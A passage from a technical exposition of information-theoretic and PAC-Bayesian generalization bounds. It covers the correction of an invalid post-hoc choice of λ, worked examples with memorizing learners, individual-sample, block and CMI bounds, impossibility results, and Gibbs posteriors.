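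### Why λ has to come before the data

In the average bound, E[gen(W, Z)] and I(W; Z) are fixed numbers, and the inequality holds for every λ. It therefore holds for the λ that gives the tightest bound, even if we cannot compute that λ.

The probabilistic bounds can fail on some samples. For each λ, the PAC-Bayesian inequality fails on a set of samples with total probability at most δ, and this set can differ between values of λ. The best λ is √(2n(D + log(1/δ)))/σ, which generally changes with the sample because the relative entropy D does. Choosing λ after seeing the sample creates the same winner's curse as choosing a hypothesis that way. The sample may lie in the failure set of the chosen λ, and the probability of this can be as large as the probability of the union of all the failure sets.

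Hellström and Durisi made this mistake twice in 2020. It appears in a conference paper, Hellström and Durisi (2020), *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density*, and again in the longer journal version. In both they rearranged the PAC-Bayesian inequality into

λ²σ²/(2n) − λE[gen(W, Z) | Z] + D(P(W|Z)‖P(W)) + log(1/δ) ≥ 0

and treated the left-hand side as a parabola in λ that never goes below zero. Such a parabola has a discriminant of at most zero, which leads to the bound √((2σ²/n)(D(P(W|Z)‖P(W)) + log(1/δ))). But the inequality held with probability 1 − δ for one λ at a time, not for all of them together. They used the same step for the single-draw bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, found the same mistake in a 2021 paper by Guedj and Pujol, and cite a remark by Banerjee and Montúfar that explains it.

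They call the mistake small, and in typical cases the numbers hardly move. But the uncorrected single-draw formula is false, as one can show with an extreme version of the coin example. Let there be a vast number of coins and days, and let u be a coin's gap divided by σ/√n. Across coins, u then has nearly a standard Gaussian distribution. Suppose the learner considers only coins with u between 0 and 100, and picks among them with probability proportional to exp(u²/2). This weight exactly offsets the rarity of large gaps, so the u of the chosen coin is uniform between 0 and 100. Its information density is

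ı(W, Z) = u²/2 − log(100/√(2π)) ≈ u²/2 − 3.69.

For δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is 3.00, and the uncorrected bound becomes u² ≤ 2(u²/2 − 3.69 + 3.00) = u² − 1.38. No value of u satisfies this, so a bound that should hold with probability 95% fails on every draw. The example requires an unrealistic number of coins (well over e⁵⁰⁰⁰), but the theorem had no condition excluding it.

Optimizing λ is valid when the information term is a constant. For the best of 1,000 coins, the term equals log 1,000 on every sample, so one can compute the optimal λ before seeing any data. This gives √(log(M/δ)/(2n)) with M = 1,000, which is the classical bound for a finite class, as Alquier shows in a similar example. The data-independent bounds in the 2020 journal paper still hold for the same reason. They replace the information term with a constant, and one only has to do this before choosing λ instead of afterwards.

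### The published correction

In the correction, Hellström and Durisi, *Corrections to “Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density”*, λ disappears before the data enter. The starting point is a property of the squared gap. For a σ-sub-Gaussian loss, a hypothesis w chosen in advance and any t between 0 and 1,

E[exp(t n gen(w, Z)²/(2σ²))] ≤ 1/√(1 − t).

To prove it, multiply both sides of the original inequality E[exp(λ gen(w, Z))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2n)) by the Gaussian weight exp(−λ²σ²/(2nt)) and integrate over λ. The proof thus averages over all values of λ instead of picking the best one. At t = 1 the right-hand side becomes infinite, so one has to stop a little short of it. Hellström and Durisi take t = 1 − 1/n, which gives

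E[exp((n − 1) gen(w, Z)²/(2σ²))] ≤ √n.

From here the derivation proceeds as before. Average over an independent W′, then change the measure:

E[exp((n − 1) gen(W, Z)²/(2σ²) − log √n − ı(W, Z))] ≤ 1.

Jensen's inequality over the hypothesis and then Markov's inequality give the corrected PAC-Bayesian bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

|E[gen(W, Z) | Z]| ≤ √((2σ²/(n − 1)) (D(P(W|Z)‖P(W)) + log(√n/δ))).

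Markov's inequality alone gives the corrected single-draw bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over sample and hypothesis,

|gen(W, Z)| ≤ √((2σ²/(n − 1)) (ı(W, Z) + log(√n/δ))).

These bounds replace the n in the 2020 formulas with n − 1 and add log √n to the information term. The added term is 2.3 for 100 examples and 6.9 for a million. Copies of the 2020 papers with the old formulas still circulate, so it is worth checking whether a bound quoted from them includes log √n.

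Information density can be negative, so the expression under the second square root may be negative too. Setting λ = 0 in the exponential inequality shows that the expression is negative with probability at most δ/√n, and the theorem's failure event includes those draws.

The correction also strengthens the PAC-Bayesian guarantee. Jensen's inequality gives the posterior average of the squared gap, which a further step reduces to the square of the average gap. So whenever the bound holds, it limits the typical size of the gap as well as its signed mean. Learner C, which outputs either a memorizer or its opposite, has gaps of about 1 and −1 that cancel exactly. Its corrected bound is still 2.3, because that much information goes into either hypothesis.

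We can also choose other values of t. For t = 1/2 and a loss in [0, 1], applying Jensen's inequality over both W and Z gives E[gen(W, Z)²] ≤ (I(W; Z) + 0.35)/n. This has the form of the squared-gap bounds that Harutyunyan and colleagues cite, with an explicit constant.

### Paying for a choice of λ

An older solution is to keep λ, choose k candidate values for it before seeing the data, and allow each a failure probability of δ/k. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the PAC-Bayesian inequality holds for all k values simultaneously, with log(k/δ) in place of log(1/δ). One can then use whichever value gives the smallest bound on the observed sample. The same argument works for single draws.

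Alquier compares two gr, spacings for λ. The grid 1, 2, 3, …, n adds a log n term to the bound, while the geometric grid 1, e, e², … has only about log n points up to n and so adds about log log n. For a million examples, these terms are 13.8 and 2.6. With the geometric grid, however, the nearest grid point below the best λ can be too small by a factor of up to e. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) suggests choosing the grid's endpoints by finding upper and lower limits for the data-dependent terms in the formula for the best λ, such as the relative entropy. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) also uses a finite grid and rules out tuning λ by gradient descent, since the tuned value would itself be a random variable.

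Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues divide up the samples instead of the values of λ. They round the relative entropy up to a whole number between 1 and n and choose the best λ for each of these n levels in advance. Samples with a relative entropy above n need no λ, because the bound would be useless for them anyway. Each level gets a failure probability of δ/n, and rounding costs at most 1, so for a sub-Gaussian loss the bound is

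E[gen(W, Z) | Z] ≤ √((2σ²/n) (D(P(W|Z)‖P(W)) + log(en/δ))).

Dividing into levels adds a term of log n + 1, whereas the correction adds half of log n. But the division also works for losses with heavier tails, including cases in which the best λ has no explicit formula, because it doesn't rely on the property of sub-Gaussian variables that the correction needs.

### What the bounds give for learners A and B

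Learners A and B show how these formulas behave when a learner usually does no harm but occasionally fails badly. The sample has n = 100 points from N = 10⁶, and δ = 0.05. The loss is 0-1, so σ = 1/2.

The information density of a memorizing draw comes from counting. A particular ordered sample has probability 1/N¹⁰⁰. The 100! orderings of the same points all lead to the same memorizer, so an independently drawn sample would lead to it with probability 100!/N¹⁰⁰ (ignoring the rare samples with repeated points). For both learners, the information density is therefore

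log(N¹⁰⁰/100!) ≈ 1,018.

When the output is the always-0 hypothesis, the information density is log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 for learner A and 0 for learner B, whose coin flip is independent of the data. Both learners memorize 1% of the time, so the mutual information is about 10.2 for each.

| Bound | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| PAC-Bayesian | 0.16 on 99% of samples, 2.3 on the rest | 0.28 on essentially every sample |
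| Single-draw | 0.16 for the always-0 hypothesis, 2.3 for a memorizer | 0.16 for the always-0 hypothesis, 2.3 for a memorizer |

All of these bounds are correct, but none is tight. The true average gap is 0.01, less than a twentieth of the average bound. The bound is loose because it depends on the square root of the mutual information. If a learner memorizes with probability p, its average gap is about p, but its mutual information is about 1,018p, so the bound is proportional to √p. Making memorization a hundred times rarer would reduce the true gap by a factor of 100 but the bound by a factor of only 10.

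The 0.16, by contrast, comes almost entirely from the log(√n/δ) term, which remains even when the hypothesis is independent of the sample. For comparison, the two-sided test-set bound for 100 examples at the same δ is 0.14.

For learner A, the PAC-Bayesian bound separates good samples from bad ones, although the training loss is 0 on all of them. A team that got the memorizer would compute a bound of 2.3, which is vacuous but gives them reason to doubt the training loss. The data-dependent bound is also less sensitive to δ. As δ falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the best constant bound for learner A jumps from 0 to 1, while the data-dependent bound rises only from 0.16 to 0.20 on the good samples because it already exceeds 1 on the bad ones.

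Learner B has the same small chance of memorizing on every sample, so every team computes the same 0.28. A team that drew a single hypothesis and used the single-draw bound would learn which of the two it had.

With n = 1,000, the information density of a memorizing draw grows to about 7,900, because memorizing more points reveals more about the sample. The average bound therefore falls only to 0.20, and learner B's PAC-Bayesian bound only to 0.21. The single-draw bound for the always-0 hypothesis, whose information density does not grow, falls to 0.06. Hellström and colleagues point out that the 1/√n in the average bound is misleading on its own. The bound approaches zero only if the mutual information grows more slowly than n.

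The choice of repair matters much less. The table below gives the PAC-Bayesian bounds for n = 100, again at δ = 0.05. The correction bounds the gap in both directions, while the other methods, as used here, bound only how far the population loss exceeds the training loss.

| Treatment of λ | Learner A, on 99% of samples | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap, as in the correction | 0.16 | 0.28 |
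| Grid of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Levels of relative entropy | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Best λ chosen after seeing the data (invalid) | 0.12 | 0.26 |

### Replacing the unknown marginal

All of these values use P(W) as the prior, which is computable here only because the example specifies the data distribution. In practice, P(W) is unknown.

The derivation only needs the hypothesis W′ to be independent of the sample, so W′ can be drawn from any prior Q chosen in advance, not just this particular distribution. Hellström and Durisi note that the exponential inequality then holds unchanged with log[dP(W|Z)/dQ] in place of the information density, provided that Q does not rule out anything the learner might output. The relative entropy in the PAC-Bayesian bound is now taken with respect to Q.

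Choosing a reasonable prior for learners A and B requires knowing what kind of hypotheses they output, but not how the data are distributed. One such prior puts half of its probability on the always-0 hypothesis and spreads the other half evenly over the memorizers of all sets of up to 100 points. With this prior, learner A's PAC-Bayesian bound on good samples rises from 0.16 to 0.17, and learner B's from 0.28 to 0.29.

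A prior chosen without regard to the learner gives a much looser bound. If Q is uniform over all 2^N ways to label the integers from 1 to N with 0 or 1, the complexity term for every deterministic output is N log 2, or about 693,000. The bound for learner A is then 59 on every sample, including those on which it outputs the always-0 hypothesis and never makes an error.

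## Average bounds and the refinements that hold only on average

An average bound has the same value on every sample, so it can be used to compare learning methods or to find how fast the gap shrinks as n grows, but not to certify a trained predictor. A team whose sample makes learner A memorize would compute the same bound of 0.23 as everyone else. Average bounds are more flexible because an expectation splits into a sum over examples. Bounding the terms separately gives finite values for some learners whose PAC-Bayesian bounds are infinite. Two impossibility results show that this step has no general counterpart for PAC-Bayesian or single-draw bounds.

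### Where the mutual information came from

Russo and Zou started from data analysis. An analyst computes m estimates φ₁, …, φₘ from one dataset and reports φ_T, where the choice T may depend on the data. If each estimate is σ-sub-Gaussian around its true value μᵢ, then

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I(T; φ)).

A learner can be treated as an analyst whose estimates are the training losses of the hypotheses, each with sub-Gaussian parameter σ/√n. Xu and Raginsky allowed infinitely many hypotheses and replaced the collection of training losses with the sample itself, which gives the bound √(2σ²I(W; Z)/n) derived above. Because the sample determines every training loss, I(W; Z) is at least as large as the mutual information between W and the training losses, but it can be much easier to evaluate.

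The information term is smaller when the learner is less sensitive to noise. Suppose a learner picks uniformly at random among the best 100 of 1,000 coins over 100 days, instead of picking the single best. A result of Russo and Zou implies that the information drops from log 1,000 to log(1,000/100) ≈ 2.3, which lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.11. The true gap falls from about 0.16 to about 0.09.

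The mutual information term also depends on the data. Suppose one of the 1,000 forecasters errs on only 10% of days. A learner that picks the forecaster with the lowest training loss now chooses this one on almost every sample. The mutual information is at most the entropy of W, the average of log(1/P(W)), which is close to zero when W is nearly constant. The classical bound for a finite class would still contain log 1,000.

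### Why the bound is usually not computable

Like the marginal P(W), the mutual information depends on the unknown data distribution. In principle, one can estimate it by retraining on many independent datasets. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) does this for a classifier with two weights, trained on 5,000 synthetic datasets, but estimates only the information between the weights and a single example. The dimension of the whole sample grows with n, so a reliable estimate of the information between the weights and the whole sample is impossible for large n. With thousands of spare datasets, one could also measure the population loss directly, without needing a bound.

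The usual solution is to replace the information with an upper limit that follows from how the learner works. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, for instance, is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step. The noise partly hides the gradient, so a step of size η with noise of standard deviation s reveals at most η²L²/(2s²) about the example it uses, where L is the largest possible length of a gradient. Adding up these limits over all steps gives a bound that requires no knowledge of the data distribution beyond L and the sub-Gaussian parameter. But Bu and colleagues note that with noise as small as people typically use, the bound no longer shrinks as n grows.

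### Splitting the information over examples

The average gap is a sum of n terms, one per example:

E[gen(W, Z)] = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[ℓ(W, Z′)] − E[ℓ(W, Zᵢ)]).

Each term is the average gap for a sample consisting of Zᵢ alone, with the other examples treated as part of the learner's randomness. Applying the basic average bound to each term with n = 1 gives the individual-sample bound of Bu and colleagues:

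|E[gen(W, Z)]| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2σ²I(W; Zᵢ)).

This bound is never worse than the one for the whole sample. By the chain rule, I(W; Z) is the sum over i of the information that W carries about Zᵢ given the earlier examples. Because the examples are independent, knowing the earlier ones can only increase this information, so

I(W; Z) ≥ Σᵢ I(W; Zᵢ),

and Jensen's inequality for the square root does the rest.

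For noisy gradient descent with K passes over the data and step sizes that shrink as 1/t, the split removes a factor of order √(log n) from the bound, since each example enters only K of the nK steps. The gain is small for learners A and B, which output a memorizer 1% of the time. A memorizer narrows a training example down from 10⁶ possible points to 100, which reveals log 10⁴ ≈ 9.2 nats of information about it. I(W; Zᵢ) is therefore about 0.092, and the bound is 0.21 instead of 0.23.

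The same trick does not work for the posterior-averaged gap, even though that gap is also a sum over examples. A probabilistic bound must control how the n terms vary together from sample to sample, and treating the other examples as random noise discards that information.

### A learner with infinite information and a small gap

The split matters most for deterministic learners on continuous data. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) analyzes a simple case. The examples are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1, the learner outputs their average W, and the loss is the squared distance (w − z)², capped at 1.

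The difference W − Z′ has variance 1 + 1/n, while W − Zᵢ has variance 1 − 1/n because the average W includes Zᵢ. The expected loss rises by about 0.2 per unit of variance near 1, so the true average gap is about 0.4/n, or 0.004 for n = 100.

The whole-sample bound is infinite for every prior. Even a prior that puts positive probability on individual hypotheses can do so for at most countably many of them, and W equals one of those with probability zero.

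Now divide the sample into n/m blocks S₁, S₂, … of m examples each. Write P(W|Sⱼ) for the distribution of W when only block Sⱼ is known and the remaining examples are random. For any prior Q, the block-sample bound is

E[gen(W, Z)] ≤ √((2σ²/n) Σⱼ E[D(P(W|Sⱼ)‖Q)]).

With m = n this is the ordinary average bound, and with m = 1 it uses single examples. For the sample mean, P(W|Sⱼ) is Gaussian with variance (n − m)/n². The other n − m examples thus supply the randomness that the learner lacks, and the relative entropy is finite for every m < n. Frey and colleagues choose a Gaussian prior with the same variance, centered on μ. The expected relative entropy is then m/(2(n − m)) per block, and since a loss in [0, 1] has σ = 1/2,

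E[gen(W, Z)] ≤ ½√(1/(n − m)).

The paper prints ½√(1/(2(n − m))), which is too small by a factor of √2. The error comes from a wrong constant in Pinsker's inequality, which the proof uses to turn relative entropy into a difference of losses. The paper's separate result for sub-Gaussian losses gives the value above.

For n = 100, the bound is 0.050 with single examples and 0.071 with two blocks of 50. These values are useful, but the bound shrinks as 1/√n while the true gap shrinks as 1/n. Bu and colleagues found the same mismatch for the squared loss without the cutoff, where the true gap is 2/n in one dimension. The rate of an average bound is therefore only an upper limit on the true rate, and comparing two methods by their bounds can mislead.

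Larger blocks can give a better bound than single examples when the prior is not the marginal distribution of W. The prior used here is centered on μ, which the learner does not know and is trying to estimate. Any prior other than the marginal adds D(P(W)‖Q) to the expected relative entropy, and the block-sample bound includes this term once per block. For n = 100 and a Gaussian prior with the variance of W but a mean that is off by 0.1, the bound rises to 0.50 with single examples because the term is included a hundred times. With two blocks, it is 0.09. Frey and colleagues accept that their bounds are not directly applicable without some information about the data distribution, and suggest bounding the block terms through properties of the learner, as others do for mutual information.

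### Conditional mutual information

Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou took a different route to finite bounds in 2020. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, describe the setup. Draw 2n examples, arrange them in n pairs, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training sample. Write Z̃ for all 2n examples and R for the n coin tosses. The conditional mutual information (CMI), I(W; R | Z̃), measures how much the hypothesis reveals about which examples the learner trained on, to someone who can see all 2n of them. For a loss in [0, 1],

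E[gen(W, Z)] ≤ √(2I(W; R | Z̃)/n).

The extra examples exist only in the analysis, and the learner trains on n examples as before.

CMI is always finite because the n coin tosses have only 2ⁿ outcomes, which limits the information W contains about them to n log 2. At this maximum, the bound equals √(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18, which is vacuous. The sample mean of Gaussian data reaches the maximum because, with probability one, no two selections from the 2n examples have the same average, so W determines every coin toss.

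Splitting also helps here, by measuring the information W carries about one coin toss given only the corresponding pair. Lu and colleagues find that, for the sample mean of binary data under squared loss, the resulting bound shrinks as 1/√n.

CMI is a clear improvement for learners A and B. A memorizer reveals all 100 coin tosses, so its CMI is 100 log 2 ≈ 69. Its information density was much larger, at 1,018, because identifying 100 points among a million takes much more information than picking one from each of 100 known pairs. The table compares the bounds for n = 100.

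| Information measured | Gaussian sample mean | Learners A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | infinite | 0.23 |
| Two blocks of 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Single examples | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| CMI, all pairs together | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| True average gap | 0.004 | 0.01 |

### Recent work on CMI

One alternative to the setup with 2n examples is a leave-one-out version, which uses n + 1 examples and the information that the hypothesis gives about which one the learner did not see. This takes less computation, since there are n + 1 possibilities instead of 2ⁿ, but the bound can be much looser. Lu and colleagues show this for data that are 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, again with the sample mean as the hypothesis. The missing value can be computed from all n + 1 values and the average of the other n, so the information approaches the entropy of a single example as n grows. For p = 0.4, the bound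 levels off near 0.58, although the true gap is 0.48/n.

Their framework leaves out m examples from a total of n + m and can divide the total into blocks. Suitable choices of m and the number of blocks reproduce the leave-one-out bound and the pair-by-pair bound. If the set of hypotheses is finite, CMI becomes ordinary mutual information as m goes to infinity, so CMI bounds and mutual-information bounds are two ends of one scale. Intermediate choices can give tighter bounds than either end. For estimating the mean of Gaussian data under squared loss, leaving out n/2 examples, one from each of n/2 blocks, gave a tighter bound than the individual-sample and pair-by-pair bounds.

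*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) addresses a more serious failure. In 2024, Attias and colleagues constructed a problem in which CMI grows in proportion to n, so the bound never shrinks. Hypotheses are vectors of length at most r, examples are vectors of length at most 1, and the loss is −L times their inner product. The dimension grows at least as fast as n⁴ log n. For any learner that comes within ε of the best population loss, there is a data distribution for which the CMI is at least of order (Lr/ε)², the same order as the number of examples an optimal learner needs.

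Sefidgaran and colleagues fix this by measuring the information in a compressed hypothesis. They project W onto a random low-dimensional space, add noise, and include in the bound any resulting change in the average gap. For the problem above, one dimension is enough, and the bound becomes 8Lr/√n for every learner.

This result fixes the method but adds little to the guarantee, because a two-line argument gives Lr/√n without any information theory. The gap in this problem is at most Lr times the distance between the sample mean and the true mean, and that distance averages at most 1/√n. Both bounds are the same for all learners, so neither can explain why one learner generalizes better than another.

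### Why single examples cannot support a probabilistic bound

For the whole-sample information, it costs little to move the absolute value inside the expectation. Xu and Raginsky prove

E|gen(W, Z)| ≤ √((2σ²/n)(I(W; Z) + log 2)),

and Markov's inequality turns this into a PAC-Bayesian or single-draw bound, though one with a factor of 1/δ. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that nothing similar is possible with I(W; Zᵢ).

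Their counterexample is the learner described earlier, which divides all binary strings into groups of n and makes the sample one of the groups. The argument works for every n that is a power of 2.

The division puts every string in exactly one group, and nothing marks the group that came from the sample. Someone who sees W therefore still considers every string equally likely to be the training example Zᵢ, for each i. So W and Zᵢ are independent, and I(W; Zᵢ) = 0. But anyone who knows W and one training example can find the others in its group. With n = 4 and strings of 20 bits, the relative entropy of posterior from marginal is about 40 nats, while the information about any two examples is about 12.8 nats and the information about any single example is 0.

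Any formula that uses only n, δ and measures of dependence between W and individual examples must give this learner the same value as a learner that ignores its data, because all such measures are zero for both. On about half of all samples, this learner has training loss 0 and population loss close to 1/2. A valid formula would therefore have to return about 1/2 for any δ below 1/2, however large n is, even for a learner that ignores its data. This rules out useful PAC-Bayesian and single-draw bounds of this type, as well as useful bounds on the expected squared gap, which is close to 1/4 here. The individual-sample average bound still holds because the average gap is 0.

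Replacing mutual information with another measure, such as a Rényi divergence or a Wasserstein distance, does not help, since independence makes every such measure zero. The CMI of one coin toss given its own pair also fails, because the division treats both members of the pair alike. But given all 2n examples, the division almost certainly reveals every coin toss, since hardly any wrong selection would form a group. Harutyunyan and colleagues bound the expected squared gap using the larger CMI that results from this conditioning, taken for each coin toss separately.

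Pairs of examples are also enough. The squared gap expands into products of the form

(ℓ(W, Zᵢ) − L(W))(ℓ(W, Zₖ) − L(W)),

each of which involves only two examples. For a loss in [0, 1], the n products with i = k contribute at most 1/n in total. The others would average to zero if W were independent of the pair, and otherwise the information about the pair limits them. The result is

E[gen(W, Z)²] ≤ 1/n + (1/n²) Σ_{i≠k} √(2I(W; Zᵢ, Zₖ)).

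As with the earlier bounds on the squared gap, Markov's inequality turns this into PAC-Bayesian and single-draw bounds. These bounds from pairs grow as 1/√δ, which is too fast for a high-probability bound.

The counterexample depends on positive and negative gaps canceling. For a learner whose gap is never negative, Markov's inequality gives probabilistic bounds from single examples. Harutyunyan and colleagues also point out that they designed their learner to capture only information about combinations of examples, so bounds from single examples may still be possible for specific algorithms.

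### Why blocks cannot give logarithmic dependence on δ

Learner A suggests that the factor of 1/δ can't be reduced to log(1/δ), even when nothing cancels. Whether A memorizes depends on the sum of all 100 indices, and a single example provides no information about whether it will. The relative entropy D(P(W|Zᵢ)‖P(W)) is 0.092 for every value of Zᵢ, so it is the same on good samples as on bad ones. The ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound remains valid because it uses the whole-sample relative entropy, which is 0.01 on good samples and 1,018 on bad ones.

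The second theorem of Frey and colleagues uses a similar learner to prove a general limit. The construction below is the simplest case, in which each block has one example.

1. The domain has about K = 3n log n points, and examples are uniform draws from it. The label is always 0, and the loss is the 0-1 loss.
2. Three of the points are marked in advance.
3. If the first example is a marked point, the learner outputs a memorizer of the other n − 1 examples. Otherwise it outputs the always-0 hypothesis.

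The learner memorizes with probability 3/K = 1/(n log n). When it does, its population loss is close to 1 and its training loss is at most 1/n. For n = 1,000, it memorizes on about one sample in 6,900, and the gap between the two losses is then at least 0.95. For blocks of m examples, the first m examples determine whether the learner memorizes, and when it does, it memorizes the remaining examples.

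This learner is harmless on average, and the block-sample bound reflects that by shrinking as 1/√n when the prior gives most of its probability to the always-0 hypothesis and the rest to memorizers. For single examples, the choices made in the proof give a bound of about 0.11 at n = 1,000 and 0.0034 at n = 10⁶.

Now suppose that whenever the average bound shrinks like this, there were also a PAC-Bayesian bound of the form aₙ + bₙ log(1/δ), with aₙ going to 0. Set δ = 1/(2n log n), half the probability of memorizing. Bad samples are now too common for the bound to ignore, so it has to cover their gap:

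aₙ + bₙ log(2n log n) ≥ (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/(3 log n)).

The right-hand side approaches 1, so bₙ cannot shrink faster than 1/log n. Even with aₙ = 0, bₙ must be at least 0.10 for n = 1,000 and 0.057 for n = 10⁶. In the usual PAC-Bayesian bounds, the corresponding coefficient is 1/n for log(1/δ), or 1/√n for √(log(1/δ)). Replacing log(1/δ) with its square root here would still prevent bₙ from shrinking faster than 1/√(log n). Because the learner is deterministic, the same limits apply to single-draw bounds.

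Frey and colleagues also show that a data-dependent bound does not avoid this problem by using the block terms of the observed sample instead of their expectations. On a bad sample with n = 1,000, the relative entropies for the 1,000 single examples add up to only about 10, while the relative entropy for the whole sample is roughly 3,900. The sum over examples grows as log n, so after division by n it tends to zero on exactly the samples where the bound needs to be large.

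The theorem assumes that blocks are a vanishing share of the sample, but the problem also affects larger blocks. With m = n/2, the same construction has a gap of about 1/2 on its bad samples, and the argument still holds with 1/2 in place of 1.

Markov's inequality still yields a bound with a factor of 1/δ when the measure of the gap is nonnegative. The theorem only limits what follows from block information in general, so a particular learner may have a high-probability guarantee for other reasons. The Gaussian sample mean has one because its hypotheses form a one-parameter class simple enough for uniform convergence to apply.

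## PAC-Bayesian bounds: a guarantee for a distribution over hypotheses

For a given dataset, a PAC-Bayesian bound limits the expected loss of the Gibbs predictor, which draws a new hypothesis from the posterior P for every prediction. With the 0-1 loss, the predictor therefore errs independently on each new example with probability E_P[L(W)]. If a valid bound shows that this probability is at most 0.1, the predictor will err on at most about 100 of every 1,000 new examples in the long run.

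### From a weighted union bound to relative entropy

The classical bound for M hypotheses allows each one a failure probability of δ/M, but nothing requires equal shares. One can fix a prior Q before seeing the data and give hypothesis w the share δQ(w). With probability at least 1 − δ, every w then satisfies

L(w) ≤ L_Z(w) + √((log(1/Q(w)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

This works even for a countably infinite class, and hypotheses that the user favored in advance get a tighter bound.

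Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe early work in which Shawe-Taylor and collaborators assigned such preferences to whole classes of increasing VC dimension. McAllester assigned them to single hypotheses in 1998, and a year later replaced the single hypothesis with a distribution P. The term log(1/Q(w)) then becomes D(P‖Q), which can also be finite on continuous classes. If P puts all its mass on w, the two terms are equal.

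McAllester's 1999 theorem also had an extra 2.5 log n + 8 under the square root, about 31 nats for 10,000 examples. Later proofs reduced this to about 5. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, used tools from statistical mechanics to remove the extra term, but the resulting bound has a parameter that the user must fix in advance.

### One failure event for every posterior

The modern proofs depend on a formula that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved in general form. For any function h of the hypothesis with E_Q[exp(h(W′))] finite, and for every distribution P,

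E_P[h(W)] ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(h(W′))].

To prove it, let Q_h be the distribution one gets by reweighting Q in proportion to exp(h(w)). Writing out the definitions gives

D(P‖Q_h) = D(P‖Q) − E_P[h(W)] + log E_Q[exp(h(W′))],

and a relative entropy is never negative. Equality holds when P = Q_h.

Now let Δ(q, p) be a convex function that measures how far a training loss q lies from a population loss p. For each sample, define

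M(Z) = E_Q[exp(nΔ(L_Z(W′), L(W′)))].

The bound follows in three steps:

1. By Markov's inequality, M(Z) ≤ E[M(Z)]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample.
2. On any such sample, the Donsker-Varadhan formula with h(w) = nΔ(L_Z(w), L(w)) gives n E_P[Δ(L_Z(W), L(W))] ≤ D(P‖Q) + log(E[M(Z)]/δ) for every P.
3. By Jensen's inequality, Δ of the two averages is at most the average of Δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, then, for all P simultaneously,

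Δ(E_P[L_Z(W)], E_P[L(W)]) ≤ (D(P‖Q) + log(E[M(Z)]/δ))/n.

The remaining step is to bound E[M(Z)]. Because Q does not depend on the sample, we can average over the sample first, holding the hypothesis fixed. The training loss is then an average of independent terms, so standard inequalities apply. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) uses this general theorem to recover many common PAC-Bayesian bounds by changing only Δ.

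Only Step 1 uses probability, and it doesn't involve the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the bound therefore holds for all posteriors at once, so searching for the posterior with the smallest bound requires no correction.

Compare this with a bound for one fixed learner. The order of the quantifiers differs:

- For every learner, with probability at least 1 − δ over Z, the bound holds for the posterior that this learner produces.
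- With probability at least 1 − δ over Z, the bound holds for every posterior.

The first statement allows each learner its own set of bad samples, but it still implies the second. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2004) shows this using a learner that, on each sample, outputs a posterior that violates the bound if one exists. This learner fails exactly when some posterior violates the bound, and by the first statement this happens with probability at most δ.

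The argument requires that the right-hand side depend on the learner only through the posterior on the observed sample. A bound that uses the marginal P(W) as its prior doesn't meet this requirement, because the marginal depends on the learner. For example, with the 1,000 fair coins from before, we can define 1,000 learners that each always output a different coin. Each learner's posterior equals its marginal, so its relative entropy is zero. For 100 days and δ = 0.1, its bound is the training loss plus 0.11, which is valid for a learner picked in advance. But if we pick the learner whose coin did best, with a training loss of 0.34, the bound is 0.45, which is below the true loss of 0.5. If all the learners share one uniform prior over the coins, the relative entropy is log 1,000 and the bound is 0.55, the same as the finite-class bound.

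Replacing Markov's inequality with Jensen's in step 1 gives a bound in expectation and removes the log(1/δ) term. The bound can still be computed from the data, and Catoni calls it an unbiased empirical bound. It exceeds the posterior-averaged loss on average over samples, but may well be smaller on a particular sample. Catoni considers selecting an estimator using this bound "a hazardous business".

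### Choosing the posterior by minimizing the bound

The simplest choice is Δ(q, p) = (λ/n)(p − q), with λ > 0 fixed in advance. For a loss in [0, 1] it gives

E_P[L(W)] ≤ E_P[L_Z(W)] + λ/(8n) + (D(P‖Q) + log(1/δ))/λ.

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for one learner, but P is now arbitrary. The Donsker-Varadhan formula also shows that the right-hand side is smallest when P is the Gibbs posterior, whose density relative to Q is proportional to exp(−λL_Z(w)). This posterior is close to the prior when λ is small and concentrates on hypotheses with low training loss as λ grows.

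On the coins, with λ = 40 and a uniform prior, the Gibbs posterior has an average training loss of about 0.40 and a relative entropy of about 2. The bound at δ = 0.1 is

0.40 + 0.05 + (2.0 + 2.3)/40 ≈ 0.56.

Tilting the distribution toward lucky coins lowers the training loss by 0.10, but the λ/(8n) and relative-entropy terms together add 0.10 back. The bound therefore exceeds the true loss of 0.5 by log(1/δ)/λ, about 0.06.

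The exact Gibbs posterior can be hard to compute for a large model. Alquier describes the usual substitute, minimizing the bound over a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians. He also warns that λ affects the predictor as well as the bound, so if the bound is loose, the λ that minimizes it will probably give a poor predictor.

### The Maurer-Langford-Seeger bound

A difference of losses is a crude yardstick, because a training loss near 0 is much more informative than one near 1/2. John Langford and Matthias Seeger used the binary relative entropy instead:

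kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

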